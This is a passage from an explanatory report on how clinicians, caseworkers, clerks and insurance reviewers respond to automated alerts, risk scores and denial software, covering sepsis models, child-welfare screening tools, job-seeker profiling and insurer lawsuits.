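Only interruptive alerts leave a clear record of overrides, and even then the count depends on the definition of an override. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses* counted an alert as overridden if the patient got the identical prescription within 48 hours, because many physicians who changed an order after an alert later placed it again. Those alerts would count as successes in a log of immediate responses.

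### Why most alerts are false

Most of a tool's alerts can be false even when the tool is good. Suppose a hospital screens 10,000 patients for a condition that 1% of them have. A tool with 90% sensitivity flags 90 of the 100 patients with the condition. If its specificity is also 90%, it wrongly flags 10% of the 9,900 patients without the condition, or 990 people. Only 90 of the 1,080 alerts, or one in twelve, are true.

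If a share *p* of patients have the condition, and the tool has sensitivity *s* and specificity *t*, the share of alerts that are true is

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *t*))

The share of alerts that are true is the tool's positive predictive value, or precision. Raising the sensitivity to 99% barely helps, since only one alert in eleven is then true. Raising the specificity to 99% makes about half of them true. Using the original tool where 10% of patients have the condition has the same effect, so the same software might work well in intensive care and be a nuisance on a general ward.

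A clinician who acted on every true alert and dismissed every false one would override 92% of this tool's alerts. One who dismissed every alert unread would override 100% and miss all 90 patients. These rates differ by only eight percentage points, so the override rate is a poor way to distinguish the two clinicians.

### The Epic sepsis model in 2021 and now

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that sells health-records software, released a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of it in 2021. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays.

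The sepsis model produced alerts for 18% of patients but missed 67% of the 2,552 who had sepsis. A warning would help most when doctors have not given antibiotics in time, but only 7% of the sepsis patients were in that position and identified by the model. Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports a 12% chance of sepsis after an alert, so staff would have to check eight patients to find one case.

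Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. They set each threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases. With the new version, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the old one. The new version was better at every site, but most of the patients it flagged still did not have sepsis.

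Those figures count each patient once, but the model recalculates its scores every 15 minutes and can flag the same person many times. When Wong and colleagues counted every high score separately, they found that staff would have to manage or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap at three Boston-area hospitals, which ran an untuned copy of the model without showing staff the results. There were 6 false alerts for each true one when counting patients, and 24 when counting predictions. A hospital comparing products should ask which count the vendor used, because counting predictions comes closer to what a nurse would experience.

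Epic responded to a 2026 meta-analysis criticising its tools by saying that most of the studies had tested first-generation models, Vaidya reports. This is a fair defence of the new version, which 731 hospitals were using by August 2025. But more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original sepsis model at that time, according to Epic's figures.

Sepsis alerts can still be useful. The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* describes a study of another system, TREWS, in 6,877 sepsis patients at five hospitals. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The study did not randomize response times, so part of the difference may reflect which patients got quick responses.

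### How alert fatigue builds

Each false alert takes a little time and makes the clinician less likely to believe the next one. If the tool is right one time in twelve, a clinician who gets five alerts a shift will see a true one about every two and a half shifts. At 24 false alerts for each true one, that becomes every five shifts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how dismissing alerts becomes a habit. The clinician then dismisses the true ones too. This resembles the low-prevalence effect in baggage screening, but the clinician is also usually trying to do something else when the alert appears.

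Clinicians give each alert less attention when they receive more of them. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research by Ancker and colleagues that found this pattern across patient visits. It also describes a medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system, and a redesign cut the number of alerts by 75%.

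Even a correct alert can add to alert fatigue if it comes too late. The first Epic sepsis model used antibiotic orders as one of its predictors, so a doctor who ordered antibiotics for suspected sepsis could raise the patient's score and trigger a warning about the condition they were already treating.

### What override rates can and cannot show

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of alerts that appear when clinicians order drugs. The average override rate ranged from 46% to 96% across the studies. In most of the studies, pharmacists, doctors or nurses then checked patients' charts against guidelines to judge whether the overrides were appropriate. The share they considered appropriate ranged from 29% to 100%.

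One of those studies, by Nanji and colleagues, covered outpatients from 2009 to 2011. It compared several kinds of alert:

| Alert about | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| A recorded drug allergy | 77% | 92% |
| A cheaper or preferred drug | 85% | 57% |
| The patient's age | 79% | 39% |
| The patient's kidney function | 78% | 12% |
| An interaction between drugs | 60% | 12% |

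Clinicians overrode the allergy and kidney alerts about equally often, but they inappropriately overrode about 6 of every 100 allergy alerts and 69 of every 100 kidney alerts. The allergy alerts mostly warned about drugs the patient could safely take, while the kidney alerts mostly deserved a response. A hospital that looked only at override rates might blame careless doctors in both cases or switch both alerts off.

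Chart review also has weaknesses. Reviewers within a study usually agreed, but that shows only that they applied the same criteria consistently. Across studies, the share of drug-interaction overrides that reviewers approved ranged from none in one intensive-care study to 84% in another, probably because the criteria and alerts differed as well as the doctors. Still, reviewers' judgements seem to be related to real harm. Five of the 23 studies examined adverse drug events, and all five reported more of them with inappropriate overrides.

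More recent data suggest that clinicians often override alerts selectively. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts from 2020 to 2024 about anti-inflammatory painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of such drugs. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts, from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a drug before, but only about 4% otherwise. Some of those overrides may have been mistakes, because past tolerance does not rule out later harm, but clinicians who had stopped reading the alerts would not have produced this pattern.

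Clinicians may also override an alert to postpone acting on it until they have more information. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 60% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. In 88% of those overrides, they chose as their reason that they would first repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient.

### When clinicians follow wrong advice

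Clinicians who dismiss too many drug alerts may still trust a diagnostic system too much. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The radiologists rated how suspicious each image looked, using the standard categories. The least experienced group chose the right category for 80% of images when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group did better, but still fell from 82% to 46%. A wrong category does not always mean a missed cancer, but it can lead to an unnecessary or delayed biopsy.

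*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors notice bad advice once they see what happens to their patients, in two online experiments with 223 physicians in total. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels meant nothing, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

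In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others, so many people missed a useful treatment because of the false label. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 for both groups, but the average was about 70 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others.

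In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered whether or not they got the drug, so the right rating was zero. The physicians' average ratings were 68 and 47.

The labels may have misled physicians partly by changing the evidence they saw. In the second experiment, physicians gave the drug to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients, or about 23 of the 30. Around 16 of those 23 recovered, which made the drug look effective. Patients recovered just as often without it, but physicians had only about seven untreated patients from whom to learn this.

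The experiments do not show that physicians trusted the labels because they came from an AI, since no group saw the same labels from another source. Vinas and colleagues had already found the same pattern among members of the public, using labels they did not explicitly attribute to AI. They acknowledge that deferring to a classification may be sensible when the disease is unfamiliar, but that would not explain why physicians rated a useless drug as effective after seeing 60 outcomes. The result weakens the case for using feedback to correct misplaced trust, at least when each doctor has to draw conclusions from their own patients. A hospital could do better by pooling outcomes across doctors and comparing treated with untreated patients.

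### Judging first did not protect doctors from a failing system

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors would notice an AI system getting worse. Their 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its advice was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

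The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. At first they did worse than the AI alone. Once the AI deteriorated, they did better than it but worse than people working without it. In the last block all the advice was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants rejected 58% of the wrong advice. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked directly whether anything had changed.

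Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's advice. In the last block, their final answers were right 52% of the time, about chance, compared with 65% for the group that saw the advice first. The accuracy of their initial answers had not fallen significantly over the four blocks, so they were changing correct answers to match the AI's wrong advice. In Agudo and colleagues' criminal-case experiment, people who judged first also lost most of their advantage once they saw the wrong advice, but did not end up doing worse than the others.

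As the AI got worse, participants' confidence in their initial answers fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Doctors may also have a legal reason to defer to AI. According to research reported in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), disagreeing with it could make them more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

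The study's AI deteriorated far faster than most real systems would, and participants had no patient to examine. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording. This mismatch should have been another clue, but it may have confused participants. A real malfunction could be easier to notice with a patient in the room, or harder if it affected only a few cases a week.

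Recording a doctor's first judgement can still be useful to the hospital, even if it does not help the doctor. Suppose doctors working alone are right 75% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to the software's. Their first answers would match the software's advice 70% of the time if the software were 90% accurate, but only 50% of the time if its accuracy fell to 50%. Tracking agreement across all the doctors could reveal that drop even if no individual doctor had noticed it. Their final answers would hide much of the drop, because doctors shift their answers towards the advice.

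### Fewer alerts, better alerts

Ranking alerts by severity is a common way to protect clinicians' attention. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* reports how this worked at a specialist hospital with three levels of prescription alert:

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 97% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54% |
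| Reminder | 52,146 | 1% |

Reminders made up 42% of the alerts but only about 1% of the interceptions. The hospital could probably have removed most of them or turned them into passive flags with little effect on safety. An interception helps only if the prescription was wrong, so the figures do not show that the hospital should have made more alerts mandatory. A false alert that a doctor can dismiss wastes a few seconds, but one that blocks the order may delay treatment.

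Muting repeat alerts can hide useful ones. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing the sepsis model for eight hours after each alert would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but not the proportion that were false. Tuttle and colleagues found that the same rule made the model's predictions little better than chance. Patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early on, and muting then hides the alert that comes nearer the onset. A hospital could instead allow a new alert during the muted period if the score rises sharply, but it should test this rule on past patients first.

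Recorded reasons for overrides are useful if someone reads them. "Patient has tolerated this drug before" is one of the most common reasons in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed. If this reason appears each time a patient renews a prescription, staff should correct the allergy record so that the alert stops. "Will monitor" is also common, but it is easy to click. The hospital can check whether the promised blood test or repeat measurement later appears in the record.

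Some alerts need to be fixed or retired because they appear at the wrong time or to the wrong person. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes an alert that was meant for staff admitting patients to the hospital but also appeared when outpatient clinicians opened the record. Another prompted nurses about suicide risk because the patient's problem list contained an old entry such as depression, regardless of why the patient was admitted. A high override rate is a good way to find such alerts, but a hospital should read a sample of charts before retiring one. In Nanji and colleagues' data, that check would have separated the allergy alerts, which needed cutting back, from the kidney alerts, which doctors were wrong to dismiss.

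### Keeping clinical skills in practice

To catch a system's errors, a doctor must be able to do the task without it, and regular use of AI may erode that ability. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied this at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

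The fall is what we would expect from Bainbridge's argument about lost practice, but the study compared two periods rather than assigning doctors to use AI at random. Changes in workload or in the kinds of patients who had a colonoscopy without AI could explain part of the fall. The study also does not show that AI made care worse overall. Knowable Magazine cites an analysis of 43 trials in which colonoscopies with AI found more polyps than those without.

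Doctors could keep in practice by working some sessions without the software, or by recording their own judgement before they see its output. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the second approach may preserve skills, although it takes longer and did not improve accuracy in their experiment. Switching the software off has a more serious drawback if it finds growths that doctors would miss, because patients in those sessions lose that benefit. For image-reading, doctors can practise without that risk on archived scans with known diagnoses, and the hospital could use their scores to check whether their unaided skills were slipping.

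## Caseworkers and risk scores in child welfare and social services

Some of the best evidence that workers can correct a computer's errors comes from a child-welfare hotline in Pittsburgh. Unlike many laboratory participants, the hotline's staff have information that the software lacks, because they hear the caller's account.

### How the Allegheny tool works

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. It uses county records to estimate a child's future risk. In its first version, the process ran as follows:

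1. Someone reports a concern about a child. A call screener checks the details against official data and adds other members of the household, according to *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), a brief from the county's human services department.
2. The screener assesses the child's safety and recommends whether to investigate.
3. The screener then runs the tool. One model predicts whether someone will report the child again within two years, and another whether the child will enter foster care. Each gives every child a score from 1 to 20, and the screen shows the highest.
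4. A supervisor reads the report and the score and makes the final decision.

If any child had a foster-care score of 18 or more, the screen displayed "mandatory screen-in", meaning that the county should investigate. Supervisors could still decline to investigate if they documented their reasons. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) reports that staff followed the mandatory screen-in default 61% of the time.

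The law requires an investigation of some allegations, such as sexual abuse, whatever the score. The tool therefore mostly affects decisions about neglect allegations. A second version in late 2018 dropped the model that predicted new reports and added a low-risk label, for which the default is not to investigate.

### A fault that produced wrong scores

For more than a year after the launch, a fault gave the tool wrong data about some families, often a zero where there should have been a history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) compared the scores staff saw with the scores they should have seen for 11,802 reports on which staff were free to decide.

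Most scores were right or nearly right. But when the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher, and only about 30% of the others. Among the families they visited in this range, investigators later offered services to more than half of those whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest. This suggests that the screeners had picked out families who needed help.

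Staff were worse at spotting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases the tool flagged as mandatory and 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the mistaken flags (the catch rate) and somewhat under 34% of the correctly calculated ones (the false-override rate). The false-override rate may overstate staff error, since a correctly calculated flag can still be wrong about a family.

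The screeners could have investigated the riskier families more often without recognising any score as wrong, by ignoring the tool and reading the files. But they did not ignore the tool entirely. Among families whose correct score called for a mandatory flag, the share investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%.

The screeners also do not appear to have noticed the fault itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have if the screen had shown the data behind each score. The system's data therefore needs checking even when screeners make good decisions on individual families.

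The protection may also have weakened since, because these screeners had learned to read the records before the tool existed. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced workers made decisions that matched the scores more closely than did the decisions of colleagues who had worked without the scores. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* reports that US child-welfare caseworkers average less than two years in their positions, so an agency could quickly lose most of its workers with pre-tool experience.

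### Racial gaps with and without the workers

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared staff decisions from 2016 to 2018 with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. They found a gap between Black and white children of 20 percentage points for the score alone and 9 for the workers. The county then sent them better data, and they repeated the analysis in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*. These are the corrected figures:

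| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |
| Workers with the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |

Keeping people in charge prevented the county's existing gap from growing much larger. But the last two rows are almost the same, so the tool did little to reduce that gap. The figures do not show how much of either gap reflected real differences in children's needs.

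Before the correction, the score alone looked 4.5 points more accurate than the workers, but with the new data it was 2 points less accurate. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can show which is better. The measure was also poor, because it counted an investigation as correct if someone soon reported the child again or the county removed the child within two years, and an investigation can itself lead to removal.

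### What the workers knew that the score did not

Cheng and colleagues also watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors in 2021. The workers' main advantage over the tool was knowing what the caller had alleged. In one case, the score was 20, but the child was already in custody, so the screener saw no use in investigating. In another, a mother had allegedly withheld her daughter's psychiatric medicine. The tool labelled the family low-risk, but the screener wanted to investigate because the allegation was serious and someone had made a similar one before.

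Workers also considered who had made the report, because separated parents sometimes report each other in retaliation and each call can make the family's record look worse. Several workers believed the tool scored poor families too high because public clinics share data with the county and private therapists do not. They may have been partly wrong, since the county says receiving benefits was associated with lower scores for 45% of families. Workers who don't know how a tool weights its data may correct for a bias it doesn't have.

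The tool predicted risk two years ahead, while the screeners wanted to know whether the child was safe now and whether there was food in the fridge. An override could therefore reflect this difference in aim, even if the screener thought the score was right.

Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed staff at the same agency and found that workers also responded to organisational pressure, including a sense that they should not disagree with the tool too often. One screener told Cheng and colleagues, "I have very limited power," because supervisors made the final decisions. The rules added to the pressure by requiring supervisors to explain in writing any decision not to investigate a flagged family, and that explanation could look damning if the child was later hurt. Supervisors did not have to explain a decision to investigate, even when it put a family through a needless investigation.

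### A randomised trial in Colorado

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) tested whether children were safer when caseworkers could see a risk score, which the Pittsburgh studies can't show. The tool, used in a large Colorado county, was similar to Pittsburgh's and predicted removal to foster care. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned households so that caseworkers could see the scores of some of the 4,681 children but not others. Teams of about five people heard the allegation, looked at the score if they had one, and discussed the case until they agreed. The score came with no recommendation, and nobody had to justify departing from it.

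Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, a result that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.068). An index combining six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment improved by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). The researchers had specified the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them. They found no significant change in new reports or removals, though the trial was too small to detect even fairly large changes in removals.

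Teams made better choices about which children to investigate when they had the score, but not by following it. They investigated about 30% of children with or without it, and having it did not make them more likely to investigate those with high scores. With the score, investigators found injuries more often among the children they visited, and the children whom teams decided not to investigate had less serious hospital records afterwards. Teams with the score also wrote slightly more about custody, siblings and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score summarised a long history and left the team more time to think about the current allegation.

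The evidence on race is much weaker. The sample included only 170 Black children. An earlier draft reported a highly significant reduction in health disparities, but that result came from a software error, and the corrected estimates are not significant.

The law did not allow the trial to include a group in which the score alone decided. In a simulation that favoured the algorithm, the score alone did no better than the teams under realistic assumptions, but the difference was too small to be sure that the teams added anything.

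In nearby Douglas County, a similar tool had little visible influence. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of discussions about 207 reports, some of which had scores. Teams looked at the score only after reaching an initial view, and changed their decision because of it just twice. They welcomed scores that matched their view, explained away those that did not, and found the middle of the scale "useless". One team worried that a supervisor might reverse its decision because of the score, but kept the decision.

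Wider use of risk scores may affect some groups of children differently from others. *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact among US Children* (Eiermann, 2024) examined more than a million investigations in 121 US counties. Where agencies adopted risk-scoring tools, they confirmed maltreatment less often among Black and Hispanic children but more often among poor children. The study was not randomised, and a change in confirmations does not show whether children were safer.

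### Objections from families, civil rights groups and investigators

A 2022 Associated Press review raised concerns that these tools might be unreliable and might entrench racial disparities. In 2023, the AP reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether the Allegheny tool discriminated against people with disabilities. Lawyers had complained that it used records of disability and mental-health treatment. One couple with disabilities, whose baby daughter the county had placed in foster care, suspected that the tool had counted against them but had no way to find out.

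The American Civil Liberties Union and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit that analyses data on rights abuses, objected to variables recording whether someone had ever been in jail or used certain services, a history that a family cannot change.

The county replies that screeners would otherwise have to decide with less information. Its human services director, Erin Dalton, said that workers should not have to make some 15,000 of these decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information", according to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*. Failing to investigate can be disastrous. CBS News describes two young brothers who died in a fire while home alone, after neighbours had repeatedly called the county and no caseworker had checked.

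The Colorado trial supports Dalton's argument for giving workers a summary of the records, but it doesn't address the families' objections. A screener can discount a score in one case but cannot remove a variable from the model. Parents who never see the score also cannot tell the screener that a record behind it is wrong.

On its web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Allegheny County still described the tool as in use. After the trial, the Colorado county made its tool available for all newly reported children, and other agencies have since adopted versions of it. Oregon dropped its child-welfare algorithm in 2022 amid concerns about bias.

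### Job-seekers in Poland and Austria

A right to override automated decisions may achieve little. From 2014, Poland's job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined the help they could get. A clerk interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the program chose the category. Clerks could change it, but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to research published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. Clerks said they lacked time, feared trouble with their superiors, or thought the program was objective.

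At this override rate, if the program put 10% of people in the wrong category, the clerks can have corrected at most 5.8% of those errors. They may have had more influence than this suggests, because they could also affect the category through the answers they entered. Discretion used this way is not recorded as an override, so nobody can review it.

Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the legal basis for the profiling in 2018, and the government abolished it the following year.

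Austria's employment service planned a similar system for 2021. It would have predicted each job-seeker's chance of finding work and concentrated the more expensive support on people with middling prospects. The model lowered women's estimated prospects, reflecting past employment data. The service stressed that advisers would have the final say.

The Austrian data protection authority blocked the system in August 2020. A court overturned the ban, partly because the advisers would make the final decisions, but the Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside in December 2023. It applied the SCHUFA judgment, under which an influential score can count as a decision in itself. The advisers' formal power to decide was therefore not enough, and the lower court had to examine how much the score would determine the outcome in practice.

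The American and Polish systems differed in several ways that could explain why the workers behaved so differently:

| | Allegheny County | Colorado trial | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information beyond the score | The allegation and full county records | The allegation, records and colleagues' knowledge | The interview, much of which the program had already used |
| Time | A supervisor can ask for a preliminary visit | A quarter of discussions lasted at least 15 minutes | Clerks reported too little time |
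| Authority | A supervisor decides | The team decides | The clerk could change the category |
| Burden of disagreeing | Written reasons for not investigating a flagged family | None | The clerk had to justify the change |

Individual Polish clerks had more formal authority than Allegheny screeners, but they lacked the time and independent information to use it. They also had to explain their decisions only when they disagreed with the computer's output.

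### Choosing when to show the score and when to require reasons

An agency that asks for reasons only when staff override the system makes agreement the easy and safe choice. It could instead ask staff to explain every decision in one sentence that cites a fact from the case. At a minute each, explaining 15,000 decisions a year would take 250 hours. If that is too much, the agency could ask for reasons on all flagged cases, whether or not staff follow the flag, and on a random sample of the rest.

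Experience in the Colorado counties suggests showing staff the score after they have heard the allegation but before they settle on an answer. In the trial county, staff saw the score early enough for it to shape their discussion, whereas teams in Douglas County saw it after forming a view and mostly agreed with it or explained it away. The tools and teams also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, the Douglas County teams held to their first judgement, while many people in the laboratory experiments abandoned theirs. This may be because a group that has just agreed on its reasons is harder to sway than one person working alone.

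The trial gives little support for requiring an investigation above a certain score. Among uninvestigated children with the top score of 20, the index of harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, but only about 0.1 above when they could. Mandatory investigations might have protected some children in the first group, but would have added little once teams could see the score.

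A mandatory investigation is easier to defend when the current allegation triggers it, as with sexual abuse, than when a prediction does. Even at a score of 20, the Colorado tool estimated a 48% chance of removal within two years. A compulsory second opinion is a better default for such predictions. A high-risk child becomes harder to overlook, and someone who knows the child is already safe can still stop a needless investigation.

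## Human review of automated denials in health insurance and benefits

A doctor who reviews claims for a US health insurer has more formal authority than a child-welfare screener. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. That authority protects patients only if the doctor uses it, and insurers have a financial reason to speed up rejections.

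### From claim to appeal

An insurer can decide whether to cover care before treatment (prior authorisation), during a stay in a facility, or after the patient has received care and sent in the bill. The steps are much the same each time, and they are similar when a benefits agency accuses someone of fraud.

| Step | What happens | How the reviewer can become a signature |
|---|---|---|
| Automated screening | Software compares the case with a rule or a prediction | The software settles which cases the reviewer sees, and when |
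| Recommended denial | Cases that fail go into a queue | The queue shows the recommendation but not the records |
| Sign-off | A clinician or official confirms or changes the result | One click denies many cases, or managers reward speed |
| Notice | A letter gives the reason and explains how to appeal | A template supplies the reason, so the reviewer never has to find one |
| Appeal | Someone else reconsiders the case | The second reviewer repeats the first one's reasoning |

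Wrong denials are also less visible to insurers than wrong approvals, which cost them money. A wrong denial saves the insurer money, and the insurer may never learn of the error unless the patient appeals.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described PxDx, a system at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers. It uses a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each illness. If a claim is for a test or treatment that is not listed for the patient's illness, the software marks the claim for denial. Former employees said that Cigna's doctors then signed these denials in batches without seeing any patient records, and one recalled that signing fifty took ten seconds.

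According to internal documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or 100 hours in total. At ten minutes each, the same claims would have taken 50,000 hours.

The cost of review explains why nobody spent those hours. Normally a nurse screens a claim and a medical director reviews it, which former executives said could cost a few hundred dollars per denial. Paying for a cheap test had cost Cigna less than reviewing the claim. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. If a proper review had cost even $200, the reviews would have cost more than the denials saved, so denying the test would have made financial sense only if doctors did not read the files.

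Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis codes. It also said that these reviews take place after treatment and so do not deny anyone care. When the reporters asked whether its doctors could reject claims without examining them, Cigna said that description was "incorrect" but declined to elaborate.

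Automatic approval is a reasonable use of such a list, since few patients would object. But Cigna did not explain in its reply what its doctors did with the claims that failed. Alan Muney, the former executive who led the work on PxDx, defended it more directly, saying that the list identified claims Cigna had a right to deny and that manual review would be an "administrative hassle".

Muney's argument works if the list contains everything relevant to the decision. Nick van Terheyden's case suggests it did not. His doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency because of his bone pain, and a $350 blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier deficiency, but he could hardly have documented one without a test. An outside reviewer read van Terheyden's medical record and overturned the denial seven months after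 the test.

Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that medical directors who rubber-stamped the software's output would struggle to comply with state law. The Hospitalist reports that Cigna members have also sued in California. That case was still ongoing in September 2026.

### The nH Predict lawsuits

Lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Humana concern software that may influence a coverage decision well before a doctor signs it. Both companies sell Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to traditional Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. Members may need weeks in a nursing facility after leaving hospital, and the software, nH Predict, estimates how long by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database. UnitedHealth has owned the tool's developer, naviHealth, since 2020.

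The lead plaintiff in the UnitedHealth case is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle at 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* by Potter (2026), a former Cigna executive who now criticises the industry.

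The plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges that UnitedHealth told staff to keep nursing-facility stays within 1% of the days that nH Predict projected, and disciplined or dismissed those who deviated. For a projected 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, so that target would leave staff almost no room for judgement. The allegation draws on reporting by the health news site STAT. The complaint also alleges that patients who appeal win more than 90% of the time.

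UnitedHealth denies using the tool to refuse care. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, can approve coverage but cannot deny it. The memorandum says they refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who review each patient's records without relying on nH Predict. The company's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, also denies the allegations about the 1% target and reversals, and says the 90% figure appears to describe the whole Medicare Advantage market.

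nH Predict could still influence denials even if physicians make every one without looking at its output. UnitedHealth says that coordinators use the tool to help set the dates on which they review a patient's stay, though they can choose other dates. If managers also pressed coordinators to meet the projections, as the plaintiffs allege, the tool would affect which cases reached physicians and how early, and careful review of each file would not remove that influence.

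In 2025 the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims survived, and they depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who make recommendations about this care (*Order*, 2026). The court also granted access to records of the company's internal AI review board, but not to the tool's source code. This priority is sensible because the code would not show whether staff felt free to disagree with the tool.

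The order cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase does not show that nH Predict caused wrong denials, because UnitedHealth handed management of these claims to naviHealth at the same time, and other changes in procedure could have contributed.

Humana also used nH Predict and faces a lawsuit with similar allegations. When the suit began, Humana said that only physician medical directors make adverse coverage decisions. In August 2025, a judge let claims including fraud and breach of contract proceed, according to MLex's *US judge allows class action claims over Humana use of AI* (2025).

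No court has decided whether either company let the software replace its doctors. The UnitedHealth plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In the Humana case, the same request was due by 15 October 2026, and Humana must respond by 13 January 2027, according to the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Order* (2026).

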